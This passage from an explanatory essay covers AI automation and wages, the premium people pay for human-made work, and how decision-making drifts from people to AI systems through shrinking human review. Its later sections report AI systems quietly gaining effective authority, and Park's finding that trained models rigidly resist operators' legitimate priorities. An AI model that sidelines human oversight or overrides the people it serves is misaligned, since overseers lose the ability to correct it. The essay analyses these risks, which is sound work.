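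| Machine compute (operations a second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | almost 100% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.8% |

Restrepo's figure for today's computing power comes from a 2023 estimate and equals 1,000 brains at the high end of the range for operations per brain. Even if computing power has grown a hundredfold since then, it would have to grow another 80,000-fold to match humanity, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. At 10¹⁶ operations per brain, the remaining growth would be 800-fold and take about ten years on the same assumptions. Restrepo also cites a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴, at which the labour share would be too small to measure.

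These dates are very uncertain, partly because the model uses the brain as a stand-in for the compute an AI system needs to do a person's job. Better software reduces that amount. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its collection *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. The first range is equivalent to one agent for every 47 to 240 people. These agents can't yet do every job, but the estimates suggest that machines could match the human workforce much sooner than the brain comparison implies.

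Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Most of the progress in language models between 2014 and 2023 came from spending more on compute, and they argue that once efficiency gains run out, costs will rise in proportion to compute. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall in cost is far steeper, but it covers only running a model on a test. A firm also has to pay for cameras, installation and connections to its existing equipment.

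Labour's share of income could fall a long way before full automation. State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* summarises Anthropic's model of the US economy up to 2030. In the model's most aggressive scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but total pay rises by only about 0.5%, so the labour share drops from 60% to 45.2%. Workers as a group are no poorer, but almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

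### Why average wages might rise

Restrepo's result is consistent with comparative advantage, even though his AI systems end up doing both jobs instead of specialising. In David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and its costs determine the prices. In the small economy, the AI systems correspond to the large country and the people to the small one, which specialises.

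The principle guarantees only that people do at least as well by trading as they would on their own, where they made 0.83 deals an hour. Suppose the AI systems learn to answer 400 letters an hour instead of 40. A person's letters now save the AI systems so little time that drafting contracts pays better, and the wage drops from 2.5 deals an hour to 0.91. It can't fall below 0.83, because people would then earn more by making deals among themselves. But 0.83 deals an hour may not buy enough food, and the principle sets no lower limit on people's share of output.

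Restrepo uses a similar idea to show that total wages rise. He imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce the old way and earn the old wage. If markets already put everyone to their most productive use, the move can't increase total output, so the workers must have been adding, and earning, at least as much outside the zone. The argument still holds when compute is cheap, because everything compute produces is then cheaper too, and a low money wage can still buy a lot.

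Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work. Suppose the 250 AI systems could draft contracts but not answer letters. The 100 people would answer 1,000 letters an hour, enough for 500 deals, and most of the AI systems would stand idle. Their owners would undercut one another until drafting cost almost nothing, and the people would earn nearly all of the 500 deals, or about five each. When the AI systems learn to answer letters, output rises from 500 deals to 2,750, but the wage falls by half, from about 5 to 2.5, which is still three times what people earned before there was any AI.

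A zone without *further* automation would not protect people either. They would want to bring today's computers with them, and would have to pay as much for them as those computers could earn in the fully automated economy. Thompson and colleagues also cite David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of workers' jobs.

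Restrepo's account of the transition allows for such losses. If AI can do a task before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile, firms automate gradually. Some workers' pay dips for a while as they move to other tasks, but total wages keep rising. If compute is already plentiful when a software breakthrough lets AI do the task, firms automate it immediately. Pay then drops suddenly for anyone whose skills aren't useful elsewhere, while people whose work AI can't yet do may earn large premiums until that work is automated too. So workers as a group could lose at some points during the transition, even though they eventually earn more than earlier generations did.

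### When land and energy run short

The people in Restrepo's zone would also need fields, water and electricity. He acknowledges that his proof fails if the economy relies on other scarce inputs, because the zone then has to compete with the AI economy for them. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as one such input. In a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett bases a forecast on this problem.

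Take an economy in which

output = land^0.3 × labour^0.7

With these illustrative exponents, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.7%, and landowners receive 30% of output while labour receives 70%. Suppose machines multiply the amount of labour by 100 while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises 25-fold, but each unit of labour has a hundredth as much land to work with and adds only about a quarter of what it did before. Because machines can do anything people can, competition pushes the human wage down to about a quarter of its earlier level. Every further tenfold increase in labour halves the wage.

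Barnett expects factories, roads and other physical capital to be the scarce input in the short run. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge project. He considers this shortage temporary because AI systems could also help build railways. Land is a more lasting constraint. If we could copy the whole Earth, with all its people, machines and fields, output would double and wages would stay the same, but we can't make more land the way we can make more machines.

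Better technology could offset the fall in wages, but in the land example productivity would have to quadruple to cancel the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour. Restrepo extends his model to AI systems that do research, where technology improves more slowly than compute grows because ideas get harder to find. If doubling the level of technology takes four times as much compute, a hundredfold increase in compute raises technology tenfold. Applied roughly to the land example, this makes the wage 2.5 times as high as before. If doubling technology takes 16 times as much compute, the wage ends up about 20% lower than before. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI research systems.

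Barnett thinks technology may well stay ahead for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must slow at some point, and more machines will then mean lower wages. This is a good argument about the very distant future, but it does little to support a forecast of lower wages in the next hundred years. For that to happen, either technology would have to slow much sooner or machines would have to multiply extremely fast.

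Scarce land also kept wages low before the Industrial Revolution, but when they fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Under full automation, machines would replace the lost workers, so wages could fall to the cost of running a machine that does the same work. That could be much lower than the cost of keeping a person alive. Suppose a field can either feed one person or power machines that do the work of 50 people. Even if the machines cost half of what they earn, their owner could pay 25 people's wages in rent for the field, far more than a farmer could pay by selling the food to someone on a single wage.

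Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. He allows for laws that protect human workers, for customers who prefer them, and for a period in which people don't trust AI to govern or manage. He doesn't derive these odds from a model.

He and Restrepo disagree less than it might seem. If output in the land example used to be 100, workers received 70 and landowners 30. After the hundredfold increase in labour, output is about 2,512, of which human workers receive 18, landowners 754, and the owners of the machines 1,741. Someone who owns an average share of the land is therefore much richer, even without owning any machines. Restrepo notes in a footnote that people own land as well as labour, and that their combined income from the two still rises. But many people who can work own no land, and those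 who own no machines either are left with a quarter of their old income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, likewise expect wages to collapse and most people to become much better off, because people also have other income, such as from investments. Whether most people do become better off depends on who owns the land and the machines.

### When the young can't afford to save

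Wages can also fall because buildings and equipment are scarce, even if land is plentiful. Savings pay for these, and much saving comes out of wages. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) describes how automation could use up the savings it depends on. The figures below come from the paper's 2018 revision.

In the model, people work and save when they are young and spend everything when they are old. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years. The economy produces "corn", which stands for anything machines can make, and "prayer", which stands for services only people can provide. Corn requires physical capital and software code. Skilled workers either write code or provide services.

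At first, code becomes useless after one period. Then an invention allows 70% of it to remain useful in the next. This makes code worth more, so programmers' pay rises and more workers take up programming. But as old code accumulates, later programmers have to compete with it, so most of them go back to providing services, and pay falls. The young then have less to save, and some of their savings go into buying the rights to old code instead of new equipment. With less equipment, new code is worth less too, which lowers pay further.

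The outcome depends heavily on how much the young save:

| Change from the starting level | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |

With low saving, the stock of physical capital shrinks by about 65% and the labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. The generation that is young when the invention arrives gains the equivalent of a 14.2% rise in lifetime income, but generations born much later are 16.5% worse off than they would have been without it. This happens even though machines in the model can never provide services, so wages can fall substantially without full automation.

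In the low-saving case, the shortage of capital more than doubles the interest rate. If parents cared about their descendants as much as about themselves, they would respond by saving more, and the decline wouldn't happen. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff argues that there is hardly any evidence of such concern in rich countries, where older generations have left their heirs large public debts and environmental damage. He also says one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

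The weakest assumption is probably that the old spend everything. Very rich people often die with large fortunes, and automation would shift income towards them. Their savings could pay for the equipment that workers can no longer afford. Kotlikoff replies that owners with more than they can spend would move the excess abroad, particularly if they feared the government would take it. That could leave one country short of capital, but not the whole world. The decline also disappears if code can fully replace physical equipment. Benzell and colleagues have therefore shown that automation can make later generations poorer, but not that it is likely to.

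### What workers could still withhold

Restrepo and Barnett both assume that people receive what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues question whether this would last if the shareholders of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics. These shareholders could change how income is divided, and people might then need transfers to live on.

Restrepo ends his paper by observing that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation nobody would miss them. In the small economy without AI, a walkout by 50 of the 100 people cuts output by half. With 250 AI systems it cuts output by 4.5%, and with 2,500 by 0.5%. The wage is 2.5 deals an hour in both AI cases, so workers could not tell from their pay alone that a strike had lost most of its effect on output.

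## Whether a preference for human work keeps labour valuable

Restrepo's cap on wages rests on the assumption that enough compute can replace anyone. That assumption fails for human-intrinsic goods, whose value depends on a person having made or performed them. Even if a robot played every note of a piano recital perfectly, some of the audience would rather hear a human pianist. If enough people feel this way about enough things, labour could stay valuable however capable machines become. This is probably the strongest economic objection to the redundancy argument, because it doesn't require any limit on what AI can do.

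### How a mild preference could dominate spending

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a weak preference could be enough. He writes a person's satisfaction as

*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most one. A person can live well without any human services, and even the first unit of them adds only a tenth as much as the first unit of machine-made goods.

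In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit of each good is worth to buyers, which is 10e^−*K* for machine-made goods and e^−*L* for human services. The number of machines can grow without limit, but each person has only so many hours to work. If *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, spending changes as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Machine-made goods that one unit of human services can buy | Share of spending on human services |
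|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Labour's share rises down the table because the value of another machine-made good falls faster than the quantity grows, not because people enjoy human services more. Between *K* = 5 and *K* = 10, the quantity doubles but the value of another unit falls by a factor of about 150. In general, labour's share rises whenever doubling the supply of machine-made goods cuts the value of another unit by more than half. This must happen eventually if there is any limit to the satisfaction these goods can provide.

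Human services are also a luxury in this example. Suppose the average person has a budget of 1, which buys five units of machine-made goods and one of human services. Anyone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on human services. So labour's share also rises when people in general get richer.

Trammell argues that standard growth models hide this possibility. Economists usually treat the economy as producing a single thing, "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, labour keeps a large share of income only if making machines always requires people. But hardly anyone would pay extra for a robot because a person worked in the factory that built it. If we model the production of machines separately from the production of things people consume, robots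 can build more robots without human help while only people can give concerts, and the price of a robot measured in concert tickets keeps falling. Economists also often assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries.

### What else people could spend money on

Despite his own example, Trammell expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that human services will compete for spending with other things machines can't multiply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, raw materials and clear flight paths for private jets, and with goods that patents keep scarce. Human performance does not start with a larger share of spending than minerals. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2% of GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together account for 1.1%, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

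Other goods keep their value because people use them in contests. If every country doubles its number of military drones, each drone adds about half as much to its owner's relative strength, so total spending on drones stays roughly the same. Spending could also fall or rise, depending on how the contest works. When both sides in a lawsuit already have excellent lawyers, the evidence may decide the case however much more they spend, and legal services would then take a shrinking share of income. But if the larger army almost always wins, an extra drone stays as valuable as before, and military spending can keep growing as a share of income. This possibility fits the redundancy argument well, because a state under threat can't safely spend on concerts while its rival buys drones.

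Some wants also have no obvious ceiling. People may always want more years of life, or more research into new products. A utilitarian who wants to create happy artificial minds might value the trillionth as much as the first. A few such people would be enough to drive down labour's share of income, because people who never tire of what capital can produce save more and eventually own most of the wealth.

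Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, debated this with Trammell in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas agreed that people who want wealth for its own sake would have this effect, but said that most people want comfort and admiration, and that the great industrialists built libraries. Trammell replied that such fortunes broke up because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Future fortunes may not break up this way if rich people live much longer or find better ways to control what their heirs do.

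Human services also take time. To show why this matters, Trammell changes the formula to

*u*(*K*, *L*) = (1 − *L*) · *N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. A person who spends all of their time on human services gets one unit of satisfaction, while one who spends it all on machine-made experiences gets *N*(1 − e^−*K*). Once that exceeds 1, people stop buying human services altogether. If *N* is 2, this happens when *K* passes about 0.7, and if *N* is 0.9 it never happens. Beyond the threshold, people would turn down a concert ticket even if it were free. Trammell compares this to passengers who prefer driverless taxis and wouldn't take one with a driver at any price. Appetite and space at home impose similar limits, since every meal cooked by a person displaces one that a machine might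 cook better.

The sudden switch follows from the assumption that every hour of human services is worth the same. If people value the first concert of the year more than the fiftieth, they would still go to a few. The argument also applies better to entertainment than to care. Parents who hire a childminder gain time, and a patient spends a few minutes hearing a diagnosis whether it comes from a doctor or a machine.

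### Relational work and new goods

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more optimistic. He expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where a person's involvement is part of a product's value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. In the interview with Patel, he said a doctor was a better example than a ballerina, because AI might take over every task except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them, and patients might still pay more for a human doctor to do that.

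Imas begins with how spending changes as countries grow richer. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2% do today, although people eat more. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. He also notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He claims that labour's share will remain substantial, but not that it will hold steady.

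Imas adds that relational services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. However, most of these workers have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet. Parents who pay for a human teacher today have never had to choose between that teacher and an equally good machine at a hundredth of the price. Imas concedes that economists lack data on how much more people would pay to keep a person involved, and says that his case fails if the premium is too small or too rare.

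In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson also starts from farming, which occupied 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later. People who left the land moved into kinds of work nobody had imagined, and he cites his own job as a professional podcaster as a recent example. Replying to "Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay by Patel and Trammell on inequality under full automation, Thompson expects the next new jobs to depend on people's desire for one another. He argues that nobody will impress a lover with a flawless gift that any robot could make, so courtship alone could support a whole economy.

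If he is right, machines couldn't take over these new jobs as soon as they appeared, because the jobs would exist only for people. But the history of farming is weak evidence for this. Former farm workers mostly found jobs in factories and offices because machines couldn't do that work, and few customers cared whether a person did it.

Trammell thinks both optimists overlook new goods that machines will make. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead people invented cars and smartphones, and still spend almost nothing on singers. The same thing happened on a smaller scale to Coca-Cola's original drink. The company can restrict supply to keep the price up, but the drink's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under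 20% today because competitors kept inventing other drinks. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income has fallen because technology has created new uses for capital.

Imas accepts Hubmer's finding but interprets the history differently. He argues that factories displaced craftspeople because most households could afford only the cheap machine-made version. Once such goods cost almost nothing, he expects people to go back to paying for human work, as billionaires already do when they buy handmade clothes. In a comment below the essay, apparently by Trammell, the commenter replies that billionaires can choose only among today's goods. A rich household's spending in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how Americans spend now, because most of what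 they buy had not been invented. This objection seems right for the long run, provided AI keeps inventing things that people want. It is weaker for the next few decades, when cheap goods could become plentiful before there are many new ones.

### What people pay for human-made work

People say they prefer human work, but experiments with real money have produced more mixed results. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated the same painting lower for beauty and worth when researchers labelled it as AI-made. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person, though saying so in a survey costs nothing.

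Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the first part of a short story by OpenAI's GPT-4. They told half of them that ChatGPT had written it and let the rest believe that it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, particularly for authenticity and literary merit. Yet the average amount that readers would give up from a 50-cent bonus to read the ending differed by only 0.2 cents between the two groups, and both groups were willing to do almost the same amount of typing for it. More than a third of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label made no significant difference to what they offered. However, all the participants had already started the story when they made their offers, and some might have refused to begin one labelled as AI-written.

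In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people compete with AI in a small market for computer games. Human designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent and could test and revise their games, while an AI system working alone had one attempt at each. The three studies involved 1,025 people in total. In the first, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by human amateurs. In a later study, the AI also beat professionals from creative industries. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when players didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

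These are cheap digital products made by strangers, and someone choosing a game to play for a minute has far less at stake than a parent choosing a teacher. Players also knew that the human designers had used AI, which may have weakened any appeal of human design. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their results may not extend to star performers or to buyers who know the maker.

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, and found that being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it but by only 21% if AI had. In separate experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. A preference for exclusive goods could support a lot of skilled work, because an artist can't mass-produce unique objects, but it also means that some people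 have to go without.

Evidence from real markets is hard to interpret because buyers may care more about quality than about who made the product. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one in six new models at CGTrader, an online shop for 3D models, is AI-generated, but that these earn only one dollar in every 90. The company's chief executive says that customers want high quality and that human designers still provide more of it. That advantage could disappear as AI improves. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an image marketplace that admitted AI-generated pictures, and Rogelberg reports that buyers there moved towards the AI-generated images.

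Ben Thompson predicts that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable, and research described by Columbia Business School partly supports him. People valued human-made art more highly when they compared it with AI art than when nobody mentioned AI. But the school also says that AI may lower the market value of art overall.

Imas's leading example is Starbucks, which cut café staff and automated more, decided that this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. Of these changes, only the notes need a human touch. The company told Fortune (2026) that it still intends to expand its use of AI wherever this helps staff and improves service.

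### Who would earn the money

If Imas is right, many people would not be redundant in the strict sense, since somebody would still have an economic reason to employ them. But Trammell points out that labour's share could stay high because of a few top entertainers while everyone else's wages dwindled as a share of GDP. A premium for human care would spread income much more widely than a premium for human stars, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, while one singer can perform for a billion people through a screen.

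Even if labour's share of income is high and spread across millions of people, they might have little influence. In Trammell's first example, human services account for 9% of spending when *K* is 1 and 99% when *K* is 10. If everyone who provides them went on strike, consumers would lose about 9% of their satisfaction in the first case and only about 6% in the second. These percentages take the formula's units literally, but the point holds more generally because a service's price reflects what one more hour of it is worth when machine-made goods are plentiful. That price can be very high even if people could live comfortably without the service. If people worked only in human-intrinsic jobs, a general strike would close theatres but leave farms, power stations and armies running.

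The workers would also depend on whoever could pay them. If the owners of capital receive most of the other income, they will be the main customers for private tutors, chefs and musicians. A tutor who offends one family can look for another, so is more independent than someone who lives on state payments alone. In Patel's interview, Imas warns that people who depend on such payments are at the mercy of whoever is in power. But tutors have little power over rich families as a group if their only threat is to stop giving lessons. Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material wants are met. It may not matter for their comfort, but the owners could still decide what the robots build and whom they protect.

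People might want human judges and legislators for much the same reason that they want human pianists, and this preference would preserve more human influence than a preference for human musicians. Trammell told Patel that he expects the preference for human officials to be temporary, because a political system run by AI would probably outcompete other systems once it was much more efficient.

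## How decisions pass from people to AI systems

People may remain judges, directors or loan officers but stop making the decisions that go with those jobs. This is harder to notice than losing a job, because they can keep their pay, their title and the right to overrule the AI. For example, Hammer Co.'s chief executive could own every share in the company while AI agents choose its suppliers, prices and products. The chief executive would approve whatever the agents propose, because rejecting a proposal means finding a better one, and the agents know far more about the hammer market.

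In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from effective authority, which they call real authority and which means actual influence over the decision. Effective authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, as Park (2026) summarises their point in *Behavioural feasible set*. If a director has one afternoon to consider a merger that a subordinate has studied for six months, the director will usually follow the subordinate's advice, although only the director can approve the deal.

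Even a perfectly loyal subordinate can end up with effective authority. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, cites Wouter Dessein's finding that delegation is efficient only when the two parties want similar enough things. So an owner has more reason to hand decisions to an aligned AI system than to an unreliable one. This doesn't necessarily harm the owner, since a shareholder who has never picked a supplier can still dismiss the board.

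### Advice and options

Delegation can go through five stages. An AI system first gives advice, then selects the options a person chooses from, then makes choices that a person approves, then makes choices that a person spot-checks, and finally acts with nobody checking.

A loan officer might read each application and then ask an AI system for a second opinion. The lender gains if the advice prevents bad loans. It gains more if the officer asks for the advice before reading the file, because the officer then gets through more files. But an officer who works this way loses the habit of forming a view alone.

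Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a personal version of this dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to lead the user to believe something false, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human rater's, a lenient standard on a four-step scale.

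Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. Signs that a user had already acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

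Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than average. These users had no rivals to keep up with, so competition can't be the only reason people hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues didn't count delegating technical tasks as a risk, so we can't infer much from the low rate for software about who makes the decisions in a software company.

In the next stage, the AI system selects the options. It might pick ten borderline applications out of 100 and give the loan officer a summary and a recommendation for each. The lender needs fewer officers, and those it keeps spend their time on hard cases. But they stop seeing ordinary applications, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge whether the system picked the right ten.

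Park argues that a system that chooses which options managers see can hold effective authority even when managers keep the right to approve the decision. Most firms also rent their AI from a vendor, whose training limits what the system will recommend. Park gave 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before Meta's alignment training and one from after. The trained version of Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the firm's circumstances justified a change. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so. Managers remain responsible for the decision, but they can't change the vendor's limits by writing better instructions.

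Park uses "alignment" to mean training towards values the vendor chose, such as safety and honesty. A system that resists its operator's legitimate priorities is not fully aligned in the narrow sense, so firms with aligned AI would largely avoid this rigidity. But their managers would still see only the options the system had picked.

### Approval without comment

Once the AI system makes the choice and a person approves it, careful review starts to look like a delay, and competition rewards the firm whose reviewers approve quickly. These reviewers lose the understanding that comes from working a decision out, and with it the ability to say what the system should have done instead.

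Software companies keep good records of this stage. A developer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers reached it in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

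| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

By a rough calculation from these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

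The company seems to have suffered no immediate harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss slow-growing defects and code that is hard to maintain. They chose a company with many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so they regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

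Evidence from other projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", whose work shows strong signs of automation, fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

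*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. But in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, though AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. So people still review some of what AI writes, but as the volume grows, they have to choose which parts.

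### When skipping review pays

Suppose the lender's AI system decides 1,000 applications an hour and a reviewer can check 20. With one reviewer, the backlog would grow by 980 applications an hour. Checking every application would take 50 reviewers. At $40 an hour each, they would cost the lender $2,000 an hour, or $2 per decision.

Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The lender could save money by having reviewers check only the 100 decisions that the AI system flags as least certain. If these contain six of the ten errors, five reviewers can check them and catch 4.8 errors on average. The table shows the combined hourly cost of the reviewers and the remaining errors.

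| | Each error costs $150 | Each error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 | $2,300 | $4,000 |
| Check the 100 least certain | $980 | $5,400 |
| Check none | $1,500 | $10,000 |

When errors cost $150, a lender that checks nothing can undercut one that checks everything by 80 cents per application. When they cost $1,000, skipping review costs it an extra $6 per application. Full review costs less than no review when

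error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking one decision

which here means whenever an error costs more than $250. If the AI system improves to one error in 1,000 decisions, the threshold rises to $2,500. An AI reviewer has a similar effect. If it catches six of the original ten errors for a few cents per decision, human reviewers can catch only 3.2 of the remaining four, and the threshold for employing them rises from $250 to $625. This may help explain why the software company could let automated review replace some human review without an obvious loss.

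Checking the 100 least certain decisions is the cheapest policy in the first column, but the AI system chooses what the reviewers see, so they won't find the errors it makes with high confidence. A random sample avoids this problem but catches very few errors. One reviewer who checks 20 random decisions an hour finds an error about every six hours. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the reviewer will find about six in an eight-hour day instead of one, and may well notice. By then the system will have made 400 errors. At this stage competition pushes the lender to check the smallest sample it can get away with, and its staff are no longer familiar with the individual cases, though they may know the error rate.

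Rare disasters can also be missing from a lender's average results for years. Suppose that once in 10 million decisions the system makes a mistake that costs $50 million, such as falling for an organised fraud that reviewers would usually spot. These mistakes cost an average of $5 per decision, so it is worth paying $2 for review. But a lender that makes two million decisions a year would make such a mistake only once every five years on average, and would save $4 million a year by not reviewing. More than half of lenders that skipped review would go three years without one. A competitor that kept reviewing because it judged the risk correctly could lose its customers to these lenders before the mistakes happened.

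The lender also compares only the costs it pays itself. If a wrongful refusal does $1,000 of damage and the applicant bears $850 of it, the lender saves money by not checking every decision, even though its applicants lose more than it saves.

### Two competing teams

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a defender of the paper's argument extended this rivalry to whole organisations by imagining two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI systems. People are in charge of both at the start. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask their AI to do the same for B, but on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

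Team B keeps people in charge, and its AI can't do better than team A's, which is free to choose any plan that B's could choose. B does worse only if keeping people in charge reduces performance, and B disappears only if the stronger team takes everything. The model assumes both. The defender's reason for the first assumption was that AI systems may be able to simulate a meeting in seconds, while people need hours or weeks to reach a considered decision.

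A critic in the same discussion questioned both assumptions. B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does, make all the quick decisions itself, and defer to people only on how to use the resources in the long run. The critic thought this would put B at very little disadvantage, and that B would have an almost even chance of winning if either team might start with a lead of up to three months. The critic also asked why both teams couldn't survive. On this view, it doesn't matter who runs the business day to day, as long as people decide how to spend the profits.

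The two sides disagreed mainly about whether keeping control would make B lose power once or repeatedly. If B loses 5% of its power once and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 95% of A's power. If it loses 1% every week, it has about 59% of A's power after a year and 35% after two. The loss might recur if people had to understand and approve each new generation of AI systems, but it might happen only once if control took the form of a single rule about who receives the profits.

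In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe AI systems that begin by writing emails, go on to supervise departments, and finally run supply chains too complex for any person to manage. They argue that each step would speed up business, so firms would need more AI to keep pace, and people would lose the skills needed to take back control. They stress that each handover would look sensible because it saves time or money. They offer reasoning but no data, and they don't consider an arrangement in which people give up daily management but keep control of the goals.

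### What happened in automated trading

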